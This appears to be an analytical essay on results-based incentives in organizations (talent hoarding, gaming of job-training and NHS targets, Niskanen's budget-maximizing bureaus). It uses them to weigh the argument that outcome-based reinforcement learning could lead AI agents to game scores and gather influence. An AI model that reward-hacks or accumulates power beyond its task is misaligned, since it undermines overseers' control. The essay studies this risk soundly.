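# Results-based incentives and the accumulation of influence in human organizations

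## Background: who is rewarded, for what, and by whom

Talent hoarding is a manager's effort to stop good subordinates from leaving the team for other posts in the same organization. For example, a manager in a manufacturing firm has a bonus that depends on the team's performance, and one of the team's best engineers is ready for a bigger job in another department. The firm would gain from the move, but the manager would lose the engineer's output and might spend months finding and training a replacement while the bonus shrank. So the manager keeps quiet about the vacancy, sends somebody else to the training course where senior people might notice the engineer, and rates the engineer's potential a little too low. In the American Economic Association interview *When managers try to keep their best workers from moving into other departments* (2026), the economist Ingrid Haegele compared this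 to the position of an academic whose best research assistant ought to be applying for a doctorate. The temptation seems to be common, since three-quarters of the managers Haegele (2022) surveyed at one large manufacturer reported that hoarding goes on there.

Economists and political scientists have described many similar behaviors. Officials press for larger budgets, executives expand their companies further than shareholders would like, and employees spend working hours cultivating whoever decides on promotions. In each case, people put some effort into gaining influence that they could have put into their work. Influence here means resources, authority, information or job security that widen what a person can later do or obtain. The pattern interests people who study artificial intelligence because developers now train AI systems by scoring the results of tasks, and organizations that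 pay for results seem like a precedent. How good a precedent they are depends largely on what the people in them were rewarded for.

### Principals and agents

The economics of delegation starts from two parties. Ross, in *The Economic Theory of Agency*, a paper of 1973, defined an agency relationship as one in which an agent acts for, or on behalf of, a principal in some domain of decisions. The principal delegates the task and sets the reward. Shareholders are principals to a company's executives, and a legislature is principal to a government bureau. In the hoarding case the firm is the principal and the manager is the agent, though the manager is also a principal to the engineer. An AI developer that sets a task and a score for it fits the definition of a principal as well. (In computing, "agent" has a different sense, a program that takes many steps on its own toward a goal, and "AI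 agent" is the usual name for such a system.)

Delegation is difficult because the principal cannot see everything. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, divided the difficulties into two types. Under hidden action, the principal cannot observe what the agent does, and cannot infer it from the result because chance also affects the result. A patient who fails to recover, for example, cannot tell whether the physician was careless or the illness was hard to treat. Under hidden information, the principal may see what the agent does but lacks some fact needed to judge whether it was the right thing to do. Arrow's example is a factory in a decentralized socialist economy. Its managers know its capacity better than the planners do, and they have reason to understate it because lower requirements are easier to meet. Talent hoarding involves both problems, since the firm does not know how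 good the engineer is and cannot observe that the manager withheld career advice.

One response is to pay for results. In Ross's version of the problem, the agent chooses an act *a*, chance determines the state of the world *θ*, and the act and state together produce a payoff *w(a, θ)*. The principal pays the agent a fee *f(w)* that depends only on the payoff. Given the fee schedule, the agent picks the act with the highest expected value to the agent. The principal anticipates this and picks the schedule that leaves the principal the most expected value after the fee, while still offering enough for the agent to take the job.

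Suppose a salesperson closes a deal with probability 0.8 when working hard and 0.5 when coasting, and finds the extra effort as unpleasant as losing $300. If nobody can observe effort, a flat salary gives the salesperson no financial reason to work hard. A bonus of *b* dollars per deal gives a reason if 0.8*b* − 300 is at least 0.5*b*, so the bonus must be at least $1,000. Even a salesperson who works hard will miss the bonus one time in five through bad luck, and one who dislikes risk will want compensation for that.

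The alternative is to pay for inputs, such as hours, procedures followed or visits made. *Agency Theory*, a review of the field by Zhang and Papagiannidis (2025), lists fixed salaries, close supervision, activity quotas and procedural audits as the usual tools. They suit work in which the principal can see the agent's actions fairly well but the outcomes are noisy or slow to arrive. Commissions, piece rates, stock options and bonuses tied to performance indicators suit work whose output the principal can measure at reasonable cost. Many jobs mix the two. A results-based incentive is pay, promotion or funding that depends on measured outcomes and not on how the agent did the work.

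Such incentives are less widespread than the theory might suggest. Arrow pointed out that the physician and patient fit the model almost perfectly, yet the physician's fee doesn't depend on whether the patient recovers. In *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, Prendergast observed that pay for results tends to be stronger in uncertain settings, although the simple theory predicts the opposite because luck makes such pay unattractive to people who dislike risk. He suggested that a firm in a predictable setting knows what it wants done, so it assigns tasks and monitors inputs, whereas a firm in an uncertain setting leaves decisions to the worker and pays for output to keep that freedom in check. If Prendergast is right, pay for results tends to go to the people with the most freedom to choose their methods, who also have the most room to spend effort on influence.

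### Output, size and the evaluator's opinion

An incentive can be tied to output, size or an evaluator's opinion. Output is what the principal wants from the task, or some measure of it, such as deals closed, patients treated or software that passes its tests. Size is the scale of what the agent controls, such as budget, staff or assets. The evaluator's opinion is what the person who decides on pay or promotion believes about the agent. The three are easy to confuse because they often occur together. A successful department tends to grow, and its head tends to be well thought of.

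Rewards for size, for an evaluator's approval, and for output lead to different expectations about influence. An agent rewarded for size will gather resources because doing so directly raises the reward. If the reward depends on an evaluator's opinion, swaying the evaluator also raises it directly. The case is less obvious when the reward depends on output, because gaining influence then benefits the agent only if it raises the measured result by more than the same effort spent on the work itself.

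*The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (Niskanen, 1968), which sets out the best-known theory of budget-seeking officials, assumes that bureaucrats maximize the total budget of their bureau. Niskanen argued that salary, perquisites, reputation, power and patronage all rise with the budget. So does the ease of making changes, which gives even a public-spirited official a reason to want a bigger budget. In the model, the bureau promises a specified output in exchange for a budget that must cover the cost of producing it, but the official gains nothing from delivering that output cheaply. As one remedy for budget-seeking, Niskanen proposed letting the salaries of the top 5 percent of a bureau's staff fall as its budget for a given output rises, which is close to a reward for results.

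Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, made a similar claim about company managers. Growth puts more resources under their control, and their pay tends to rise with sales, so they have reason to enlarge the firm past the size that would serve its shareholders best. Jensen also noted that firms tend to reward middle managers with promotions instead of yearly bonuses, and that growth creates the vacancies promotions require. The firm may well be rewarding good work, but because the reward is rank and authority, its managers acquire a stake in growth. What a reward is given for is therefore a separate question from what it consists of, and in human careers good results are very often rewarded with more influence.

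The third object, the evaluator's opinion, has its own literature. Milgrom (1987), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities and Efficient Organization Design*, argued that when managers have discretion over decisions that affect employees, the employees will waste valuable time trying to influence those decisions. Economists call such efforts influence activities. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Bargaining, influence costs, and organization*, wrote that the resulting losses include the time and ingenuity spent on these activities, the poor decisions they lead to, and whatever the organization gives up to prevent them. An employee may, for instance, withhold information from head office or neglect the current job to build credentials for the next.

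Milgrom and Roberts explained why a firm's promise to reward only output is hard to keep. Suppose management announces that it will promote the most productive worker. When the post falls vacant, management would do better to choose whoever appears most qualified for it. Workers anticipate this and work on their qualifications when they should be producing, so the promotion ends up rewarding a good impression. Arrow noted that superiors judge executives on criteria that nobody could have stated in advance, which leaves plenty of room for the same problem to arise elsewhere.

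Most of the classic theories of power-seeking officials and managers, then, concern rewards for size or for an evaluator's opinion, which limits what evidence for them can prove. For example, if officials seek larger budgets where their pay and standing rise with the budget, they are pursuing what they are rewarded for, and we still don't know whether they would do the same if rewarded for output. Talent hoarding is a useful opening case because the manager's reward is at least nominally for output, and keeping the engineer is a means of producing it. But somebody more senior evaluates the manager's performance, so the reward may also depend on that person's opinion.

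### Foresight, learning and selection

Suppose that most senior managers at some firm hoard talent. There is more than one way this could have come about.

The managers may have used foresight, keeping good engineers because they expected that losing them would hurt next year's figures. Or they may have learned from past reward. A manager might have forgotten to pass on a notice about a vacancy, kept a strong team together as a result, had a good year, and fallen into the habit without working out why it helped. Selection could also explain the pattern without any manager changing. Some managers may have hoarded engineers from the start, and the firm promoted them because their teams posted better numbers than those of colleagues who had let their best people go.

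Economic models of agency mostly assume foresight. Ross's agent calculates the expected value of each act under the fee schedule before choosing one, and Arrow likewise described a theory in which both parties decide as well as their constraints allow. Foresight, learning from reward, and selection could each produce a firm that looks much the same at a given moment, but they have different requirements. Foresight requires an understanding of how the organization works. Learning from reward can happen without that understanding, but the behavior must first occur for some other reason, and the reward must follow it reliably enough to strengthen it. Selection requires that people differ to begin with, that the differences last, and that the organization keep or promote some people based on results that those differences affect.

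### Outcome-based reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its attempts at a task. A developer sets the task, such as repairing a faulty computer program, and the system reads files, edits some of them, runs the program and eventually stops. Each complete attempt is called an episode. A checking procedure then assigns a score, perhaps 1 if the repaired program passes a set of tests and 0 if it fails. The training algorithm uses that score to adjust the system's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that choices made in high-scoring attempts become somewhat more likely and those made in low-scoring attempts somewhat less likely. The developer normally resets the environment to its original files before the next attempt, and training repeats this cycle many times. The reset removes the files the system wrote and any access it gained, but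 the changes to its parameters remain.

The training is outcome-based when the score depends on the final result, not the steps that led to it. Within a successful attempt, the algorithm will tend to strengthen useful and useless steps alike. The useful ones stand out only over many attempts, because they turn up more often when the score is high. Unlike a wage, the score can be used to adjust the system even if the system does not want it or know that it exists. The developer chooses what the score measures. A set of software tests roughly measures output, while a rating from a human judge or another AI model measures an evaluator's opinion. A score for size is less common, but a developer could create one by, for example, having the system run a simulated business and scoring the money in its account at the end.

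### The inference from organizations to AI agents

People who cite the human record as a warning about AI seldom spell out the whole argument, which goes roughly as follows. The first four steps are claims about people, on which economists and political scientists have collected data. The next three are claims about AI training and what follows it.

1. Organizations reward people and departments for results.
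2. Resources, authority, information and security of position help people to get results, or to get credit for them, in many different kinds of work.
3. People under such rewards therefore put effort into gathering influence, beyond what their work requires and against the wishes of the principal.
4. The cause is the reward for results, together with the principal's inability to see everything. It is not some peculiarity of human beings, such as a liking for status, and it does not depend on a separate reward for size or for an evaluator's good opinion.
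5. Outcome-based reinforcement learning places AI agents under the same kind of reward, since it scores the result and gives little or no weight to how they reached it.
6. Influence also helps AI agents to score well on their training tasks, so training will strengthen whatever influence-gathering they happen to try.
7. The tendency persists after training, when AI agents do real work and can gain influence that no reset takes away.
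8. AI agents trained on task outcomes will therefore learn to gather influence.

The conclusion could be true even if an earlier step is false. An AI agent might learn to gather influence for reasons that don't apply to a firm or a government bureau, or it might pick up the habit from human writing before any reinforcement learning. But if step 3 or step 4 is false, the human record is weaker evidence for step 8, and the case for that step would have to rest on evidence about AI agents themselves.

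## Why a reward for results can pay for influence instead of work

Few measures of results record exactly what the principal wants. A measure may miss part of the work, or it may rise when the agent does something the principal would rather prevent. A larger reward then leads the agent to do more of whatever raises the measure, which may include gaining influence.

*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a 1975 article, collects examples of organizations making this mistake. An insurance company's health claims division judged its staff's accuracy by counting returned checks and letters of complaint. Policyholders complained when they were underpaid but mostly kept quiet when they were overpaid, so new employees soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" In Broward County, Florida, court-appointed psychiatrists earned $325 for finding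 an elderly or disabled person incompetent and $125 for finding the person competent. Of the 598 cases begun and completed there in 1993, 570 ended in a finding of incapacity. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many cases would have ended the same way under a flat fee, and most of Kerr's examples are similar anecdotes.

Kerr's examples also mix rewards for output, size and an evaluator's opinion. Some firms hope for a leaner organization but reward managers for adding staff and budget, which is a reward for size. Others hope for candor but reward agreement with the boss, which is a reward for the boss's good opinion. A firm that rewards shipping on schedule, even with defects, is at least trying to reward output. To find out whether a reward for output could by itself lead people to gather influence, we need a model in which people are rewarded only for output.

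### Several tasks and one measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an agent who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. Their main example is a teacher who can spend effort on basic skills, which a test measures, or on higher-order thinking, which no test measures. The best bonus per unit of measured performance is

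α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the tested and untested skills, and the C terms describe how quickly effort becomes burdensome. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of untested teaching the teacher drops for each extra unit of tested teaching. The numerator is therefore the value of the tested teaching minus the value of the untested teaching it displaces. The denominator grows with the teacher's dislike of risk, *r*, and with the noise in the test scores, σ². If the displaced teaching is worth more than the tested teaching, the school should pay no bonus, even when the test is perfectly accurate.

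Holmstrom and Milgrom applied the same reasoning to home remodeling. A homeowner can easily check whether a contractor finished on time but can't easily measure attention to detail, and a job without attention to detail is worth nothing. In their model the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality. This works only because they assume that people will willingly do a certain amount of work and divide it as the client asks.

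A teacher who neglects untested skills isn't gathering influence. But Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also covers measures that respond to things the principal never wanted, such as the manipulation of accounting figures. In 1992, the economist George Baker published a model of measures that are distorted in a related way. The agent knows which actions suit the circumstances, while the principal sees only a proxy for their value. The agent puts effort where the proxy responds most, so the principal does better with a weaker incentive than the standard theory recommends. The argument doesn't depend on the agent disliking risk.

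### A worked example

In a hypothetical firm, the head of the repair department can put effort into work (*e*), getting more repairs done, or into influence (*k*), persuading head office to move the best technicians over from other departments. Milgrom and Roberts would call the second an influence activity. The firm pays the department head for output, measured by the number of repairs the department completes.

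- The measured result is *e* + 0.6*k*, because good technicians raise the department's count.
- The value to the firm is *e* − 0.5*k*, because the other departments lose more than this one gains.
- The effort costs the manager *e*²/2 + *k*²/2, so each additional unit is more burdensome than the one before.
- The manager's pay is *b* times the measured result, plus a fixed salary that settles how the two sides divide the gains.

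The manager works harder until the cost of one more unit of work equals the bonus it earns, which happens at *e* = *b*. The same reasoning gives *k* = 0.6*b*, so any positive bonus leads the manager to put effort into both work and influence. The total surplus, meaning the value to the firm minus the cost of the manager's effort, is 0.7*b* − 0.68*b*². It is greatest when *b* = 0.7/1.36, or about 0.51.

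| Bonus rate *b* | Work | Influence | Measured result | Value to the firm | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.36 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.02 |

If the manager had no way to gather influence, the best rate would be 1 and the surplus would be 0.5. When the manager can gather influence, a rate of 1 produces nearly twice the measured result of a rate of 0.51, but almost all of the surplus disappears. A firm that looked only at repair counts would probably consider the higher rate a success.

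Holmstrom and Milgrom pointed out that, besides weakening the bonus, a principal can restrict what the agent is allowed to do, and that such restrictions are most useful where performance is hard to measure. If new rules on transfers made influence four times as costly to the manager, the best bonus rate would rise to about 0.85 and the surplus to about 0.39.

So far the influence has lasted for a single period. Suppose instead that there are two years, the technicians who move in the first year stay for the second, and the manager cares equally about both years. A unit of influence gathered in the first year then adds 0.6 to the measure in each year. The manager chooses *k* = 1.2*b* in the first year, which is twice as much as before and more than the effort put into work. If the harm to the other departments also lasts for both years, the best constant bonus rate falls from 0.51 to about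 0.13, and the surplus over the two years falls from 0.36 to 0.03. A firm that left the rate at 0.51 would lose about 0.25.

It also matters whether work and influence are assumed to be separate burdens. In much of their paper, Holmstrom and Milgrom assume instead that only the agent's total effort is burdensome, however it is divided. In a single period the manager would then gather no influence, because an hour of work adds 1 to the measure and an hour spent gathering influence adds only 0.6. But if more than two-thirds of the influence survives into a second year, an hour spent gathering it in the first year adds more than 1 over the two years. The manager would then spend the whole first year on influence and the whole second year on work.

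A reward for output can therefore pay for influence even if the agent has no taste for power and nobody rewards size or a good impression. Three conditions have to hold. Influence has to raise the measure, raising it further has to be easier for the agent through influence than through more work, and the influence has to last long enough to be worth the effort of getting it. The last condition matters less when influence helps at once, as it does for the repair manager, but authority, information and a secure position often take years to become useful. Whether a real job meets these conditions is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between a repair shop and a ministry.

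### Dates, thresholds and caseloads

Most of the good field evidence on results targets comes from public programs, and it most often documents manipulation of the measure. The US federal job-training program under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 is among the most closely studied. More than 620 local centers trained economically disadvantaged people, with wide discretion over whom to admit and how to train them. *Making Government Accountable* (Courty and Marschke, 2003) describes how centers that did well on measures set by the Department of Labor received modest budget increases. The most important early measure was the share of trainees who had a job on the date the center officially closed their cases.

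The centers chose that date themselves. Under an earlier version of the program, some had kept cases open for two or three years after last contact, apparently to avoid recording them as failures. The Department of Labor responded by requiring centers to close a case after 90 days without training services. Courty and Marschke found that the centers then used the 90 days about as profitably as they could. Centers tended to close a case on the last day of training if the trainee already had a job, and as soon as the job began if the trainee found one later. They tended to keep all other cases open until the 90th day.

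*The Performance of Performance Standards* (edited by Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011) reports that choosing the date raised the measured employment rate from 47.0 to 58.3 percent, although the trainees and their training were the same.

Centers could also gain by choosing which cases to close at the end of the program year. Suppose a center had closed 100 cases, 70 of them with jobs, and needed a rate of 64 percent to win its award. It could close nine more cases of unemployed trainees and still pass, which would leave fewer failures to count against it the following year. A center just above its standard did better to hold such cases back, while one with no hope of passing did best to close them all at once. Courty and Marschke found in the records that centers closed the cases of unemployed trainees sooner at the end of the year when they were doing either very well or very badly.

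The training itself seems to have suffered. If the centers had only moved dates around, the Department of Labor could have discounted the figures and lost little. Earnings gains were smaller at the centers that moved dates the most, and Courty and Marschke interpret this as a sign that watching the caseload took staff away from training. But badly run centers might have both moved more dates and trained people less well, so that comparison doesn't settle the matter. Heckman and colleagues' volume also reports smaller gains for people who received training in June, the last month of the program year, which differences between centers explain less easily.

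The Department of Labor later switched to measuring trainees' employment and earnings over the three months after their cases closed. Courty and Marschke surveyed staff at training centers, and nine of the eleven administrators who answered this part of the survey said that case managers had begun monitoring trainees through the follow-up period. Some centers offered childcare, transportation or clothing allowances, and case managers pressed employers to keep trainees on until the third month. All the administrators said that the centers stopped contacting trainees after that month.

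Centers also had reason to admit the people most likely to find jobs anyway, a practice known as cream skimming. There is evidence that they did so, but this alone doesn't show that the program suffered, since the most employable applicants might also gain the most from training. Barnow and Smith (2004) surveyed the research in *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*. Most of the evidence showed that the targets led to cream skimming and strategic responses but did not lead centers to increase their average effect on trainees.

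From 2001, England's Department of Health published annual star ratings for public health organizations, including hospitals and ambulance services, based on about 50 kinds of targets. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) lists the rewards and penalties of such a system: public praise or shame, bonuses and renewed tenure for managers, larger budgets, and more autonomy for high performers. Managers of poorly rated organizations also faced a greater risk of dismissal.

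One target required ambulances to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. An official inquiry found that staff in a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under the limit. Those services' records show a spike in responses at eight minutes and very few just after it. Emergency departments had a four-hour limit, and some hospitals left patients waiting in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them in time. The British Medical Association reported that hospitals commonly brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring. At one major hospital, managers met the waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. The hospital's incident forms showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

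Nobody knows how common such practices were, because nobody audited the figures systematically. The inquiries that Bevan and Hood collected found them in somewhere between 7 and 33 percent of the organizations examined. (Bevan and Hood also discuss the ratchet effect, in which managers hold back good results so that next year's target stays low.)

### When paying for results raised output

Some of the improvement in England was almost certainly real. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent by the spring of 2004. Patient surveys also showed an improvement, though a smaller one. The share who said they had spent less than four hours there rose from 69 percent in 2002–03 to 77 percent in 2004–05, when the official figure was 96 percent.

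Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had public health services similar to England's but no star ratings. In March 2003, according to official figures, almost nobody on the waiting list in England had waited more than twelve months for planned hospital admission, compared with 10 percent of waiting patients in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland. Bevan and Hood, writing with data up to 2004, could not tell how much of the improvement was genuine or how much damage elsewhere had offset it. Nicholas Timmins, quoted in an LSE summary of Bevan's research, later had no doubt that the system worked and that waiting times fell sharply and steadily.

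Studies in Heckman and colleagues' volume point to similarly mixed results in schools and job centers. After Chicago's school district began holding schools accountable for math and reading achievement in 1996–97, achievement in those subjects rose sharply, but teachers also placed more children in special education, held more back a year and spent less time on science and social studies. At Jobcentre Plus, a British employment agency, team bonuses increased the number of people placed in jobs but had little effect on measures of quality.

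Koning and Heinrich (2013) studied governments that switched from paying providers of employment services partly for results to paying them only for results. Because the change was gradual, they could compare trends under the two kinds of contract. Job placements increased for the more employable workers, but the jobs didn't last any longer. Providers engaged in cream skimming and other gaming, but this had little effect on program outcomes.

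A measure that looks bad can turn out to be helpful. The American training program at first rewarded centers for keeping costs low, but officials dropped this measure because they came to believe it discouraged serious training. Centers then offered more vocational classes, the longest and most expensive kind of training. According to a study in Heckman and colleagues' volume, earnings gains fell because those classes raised earnings the least. Critics had missed that the cost measure, though not designed to do so, had been steering centers away from those classes.

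### Manipulating the measure or gathering influence

Courty and Marschke's classification, in the volume by Heckman and colleagues, helps to separate these behaviors. In marginal misallocation, the agent does useful work in the wrong proportions, such as teaching only what the test covers. Accounting manipulation raises the measure without using resources or affecting the principal's goals. Gaming raises the measure while harming those goals or using up resources. People who train AI systems call much the same thing reward hacking. Influence in the worked example counts as gaming because it raises the repair count, lowers the value to the firm and takes effort.

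Most gaming, however, gives the agent nothing it can use later to gain more influence. An ambulance service that changes a recorded response time from nine minutes to eight has no more staff, money or authority than before, and will have to change the records again next year. Extra staff brought into an emergency department while it is being measured can leave when the measuring stops. A training center could gain some flexibility by carrying unemployed trainees over into the next program year, but for 90 days at most.

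Two cases are partial exceptions. Courty and Marschke argue that managers learned more about how to move the measures than the officials who designed them. That knowledge lasts and is a form of influence, but the managers seem to have picked it up while running their programs, and there's no sign that they sought it at the expense of their work. Pressing employers to keep trainees on is closer to gathering influence, because the case managers were trying to persuade outsiders whose decisions determined the score. But their interest in those employers ended after three months, when the measure stopped counting.

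Organizations that successfully gamed their targets could also gain influence as a reward. A training center that won its award got a larger budget, and an English hospital with a good rating could get more autonomy. An organization might have gained resources over several years this way without ever treating them as a means of scoring well. Because the reward was itself more resources, such a case would provide little evidence about whether people gather influence when the reward is something else.

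The three conditions may explain why managers preferred manipulation. Changing a date raised the measure, took little effort and brought a reward within the year. The Department of Labor also reset each center's score every year. A manager seeking lasting authority would have had to wait longer for a less certain reward.

These studies may also report little influence-gathering because it is hard to detect. To show that an agent did something harmful, researchers need to know what the agent would have done otherwise, and usually they don't. Courty and Marschke note that many researchers therefore study responses that follow unmistakably from the terms of a contract, such as a burst of activity just before a deadline. This provides good evidence about a narrow set of behaviors. A center that closes its cases on the most profitable day leaves a pattern in its own records, but a center that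 spent years cultivating the state officials who set the rules for its awards would probably leave no such pattern.

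## Budget growth in government bureaus

An agency's budget is a form of influence, since officials can use it to hire people and take on new work, and legislatures usually renew most of it each year. Researchers can measure it because the figures are public. If officials pursue influence at the expense of their duties, signs of this may appear in government accounts. Niskanen wrote his 1968 theory after several years as a defense analyst and used the Department of Defense as his example of a pure bureau.

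### The all-or-nothing offer

Niskanen assumed that the official who runs a bureau wants the largest possible budget and has two advantages over the legislature. The official knows what the bureau's services cost, and the legislature doesn't. The official also offers a year's output for a year's budget instead of selling services one at a time. A baker who charges everybody the same price per loaf leaves a gain to customers who would have paid more. A baker who could offer a customer fifty loaves or none could raise the price of the lot until the customer was barely willing to accept.

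In Niskanen's example, one more unit of the bureau's output is worth 200 − *Q* to the public, where *Q* is the number of units produced so far. The hundredth unit is worth about 100, and the two-hundredth is worth nothing. The average cost of a unit is 75 + 0.25*Q*, which rises with output because a larger bureau bids up the price of its labor and materials.

A competitive industry would expand until the value of one more unit fell to the average cost. That happens when 200 − *Q* = 75 + 0.25*Q*, which gives 100 units at a price of 100. Buyers would pay 10,000 for services worth 15,000 to them, leaving a consumer surplus of 5,000.

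A bureau can charge for the whole 15,000. The total value of *Q* units is 200*Q* − *Q*²/2, and a legislature facing an all-or-nothing offer will pay up to that amount. The official would most like to produce 200 units, which would bring in the largest possible budget, 20,000. But 200 units cost 25,000, so the official has to settle for the largest output that the budget will cover:

200*Q* − *Q*²/2 = 75*Q* + 0.25*Q*²

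200 − 0.5*Q* = 75 + 0.25*Q*

*Q* = 125/0.75 ≈ 166.7

The budget is then 19,444, which equals the value of 166.7 units to the public, so the consumer surplus is zero. The bureau supplies 66.7 more units than the competitive industry. These units are worth 4,444 but add 9,444 to the bill, so consumers lose 5,000.

This bureau produces its 166.7 units at the lowest possible cost, so an auditor would find nothing wrong, but it produces too many of them. The last unit adds 158 to costs and is worth 33. The bureau's size drives up what it pays employees and suppliers, and Niskanen expected them to help it campaign for money. By his figures, even a private monopoly would serve society better. It would produce only 50 units, but its customers, owners and suppliers would together gain about 4,700. The bureau produces a total gain of 3,472, all of which goes to suppliers.

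The outcome changes if the public wants the service much more. Suppose the first unit is worth 400 instead of 200. The official can now produce every unit that has any value, 400 in all, on a budget of 80,000. The lowest possible cost of producing them is 70,000, so the bureau has 10,000 of slack, meaning money it doesn't need for that output. Niskanen remarked that an official in this position has no reason to reveal the lowest possible cost, or even to find it out. Officials also have reason to promote their services, for instance by arguing that the country must meet some military "requirement" whatever the cost.

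In Niskanen's model, officials are rewarded for larger budgets, and results matter to them only because the legislature won't fund the bureau without them. He proposed to change this by lowering top officials' salaries as the budget for a given output rises. An official who could deliver 100 units for 10,000 would then earn less by asking for 12,000. The legislature would still decide how much output it wanted. Niskanen acknowledged that the scheme would need better measures of output than governments had, and the cases of the job-training centers and English hospitals suggest how officials might have gamed those measures.

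### Slack instead of size

An official gains little from a large budget if he has to spend all of it on the public. Friedman's *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* compares two bureaucrats. Abe has a budget of $10 million but must spend $9.9 million of it on paper for tax forms, which leaves $100,000 for himself, a secretary and the rent. Bernie has a budget of $1 million and no duties, so he controls the whole amount. Friedman concludes that we should expect officials to care about the surplus they control, and wonders whether anyone had suggested this before.

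Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger argued in 1974 that officials also value slack, the part of a bureau's budget beyond what its output requires, and Niskanen largely accepted the point a year later. In an obituary of Niskanen, the political scientist David Weimer, a former student, recalls that Niskanen was already uneasy about his model because, in its most common case, the bureau produced too much but wasted nothing, which did not match his idea of how bureaus worked. In the revised version, officials care about their income and perquisites, both of which depend on the bureau's output and slack. The manager of a private firm can usually take a share of unspent money as pay. Civil service rules forbid this, so officials benefit in other ways, such as not having to keep everyone fully occupied. Officials also have reason to hide the slack, because a legislature that learned the true cost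 might cut the next budget.

Suppose the official in Niskanen's example can still make an all-or-nothing offer but cares only about slack. Slack is the value of the output minus its cost, or 125*Q* − 0.75*Q*², and it is greatest at 83.3 units. The official would ask for a budget of 13,194 and spend 7,986 of it on the work, leaving 5,208, about two-fifths of the budget, as slack. Changing only the official's goal takes the bureau from producing two-thirds more than a competitive industry to producing less than that industry, on a smaller budget than before.

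Budget slack adds to officials' influence when they spend it on things that increase what they can do later. Spare staff or a pet project can have this effect, but an easier working day does not. Niskanen's revision includes both kinds of spending, and it may describe comfort-seeking better than the accumulation of power.

### Legislatures that bargain

Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, objected that Niskanen had left out the influence legislatures have over budgets. In his model, the legislature discloses the most it would pay for each level of output and lets the official pick. Niskanen had defended this in a later book, arguing that legislators who care most about a service tend to join the committee that oversees it, and that the committee then gives the full legislature a yes-or-no choice on a large budget. Miller and Moe replied that research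 on budgeting describes appropriations committees as rather frugal. They added that if committees are the reason budgets are too large, the legislature deserves much of the blame for organizing itself that way.

In one model, the official still tries to maximize the budget, but a committee with the same preferences as the whole legislature makes the final decision. The committee can't work out the bureau's costs, so it pays a flat price for each unit. The outcome depends on whether the bureau or the committee has to disclose information first.

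If the committee goes first, it tells the official how many units it would buy at each price. With the numbers from Niskanen's example, it would buy 200 − *p* units at price *p*. The official then reports the cost that will bring in the largest budget. The budget, *p*(200 − *p*), is largest at a price of 100, at which the committee buys 100 units for 10,000, which is also what they cost to produce.

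If the official goes first, the committee does not reveal its preferences and asks how much the bureau would supply at each possible price. An official who doesn't know what the committee wants has no better option than to promise the most that each price will cover. This reveals the bureau's true average cost. With that information, the committee chooses the output that benefits it most, 83.3 units, and pays 7,986.

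| What the official wants | How the budget is set | Output | Budget | Slack | Surplus left to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest budget | All-or-nothing offer | 166.7 | 19,444 | 0 | 0 |
| Most slack | All-or-nothing offer | 83.3 | 13,194 | 5,208 | 0 |
| Largest budget | Committee discloses first | 100 | 10,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Largest budget | Official discloses first | 83.3 | 7,986 | 0 | 5,208 |

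An official who wants as much money as possible can therefore end up with 19,444 or 7,986, depending on the procedure. Miller and Moe regarded 83.3 units as the best output for society. Conybeare (1984), in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, thought they had drawn the competitive industry's supply curve in the wrong place, and he used the competitive output, which is 100 here, as his benchmark. But he agreed that Niskanen's result depends on bargaining power, because it requires a bureau that can charge the full value of every unit it supplies. A bureau that can't do this may produce less than a private industry would.

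The size of the budget also depends heavily on what happens if the legislature refuses the bureau's offer. Niskanen assumed that the public would then get nothing, and Miller and Moe kept this assumption to make their results comparable with his. Suppose instead that a refusal restores last year's arrangement, in which the bureau produced 100 units for 10,000 and the public had a surplus of 5,000. The legislature will then reject any offer that leaves the public with a smaller surplus. No larger budget can meet that condition and also cover the bureau's costs, so the official gains nothing from being able to make an all-or-nothing offer. If last year's budget was already 19,444, however, going back to it doesn't help the legislature. Miller and Moe thought that Niskanen's model fitted local school boards best. A board puts a tax proposal to the voters, who can accept or reject it but can't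 easily amend it. In a model of such votes by Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal, spending is highest when rejection would leave the schools with much less than the typical voter wants.

Officials' motives may not predict the size of their budgets. Budgets could be modest because officials want little, or because ambitious officials face a legislature that bargains well.

### Officials who prefer a smaller bureau

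Patrick Dunleavy, a British political scientist, doubted that self-interested officials would want larger budgets. He set out his alternative, bureau-shaping, in a 1991 book. Senior officials put in most of the time and political credit needed to win a budget increase, but much of the benefit goes to other people. New posts improve the prospects of junior staff, and in many agencies most of the money passes through to contractors, pensioners or local governments, so the head of a pensions agency, for example, is no better off when pensions rise.

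Dunleavy distinguished the money an agency spends on itself, such as salaries and equipment, from the money it hands to others. He expected senior officials to care mainly about the first kind, and only up to a point. He thought they would rather do interesting work in a small, well-regarded unit close to ministers. An official with those tastes might gladly pass routine operations, along with thousands of staff, to a separate agency. From 1988 British ministries transferred many of their operations to such agencies, which fits the theory, although the government had its own reasons for ordering the transfers.

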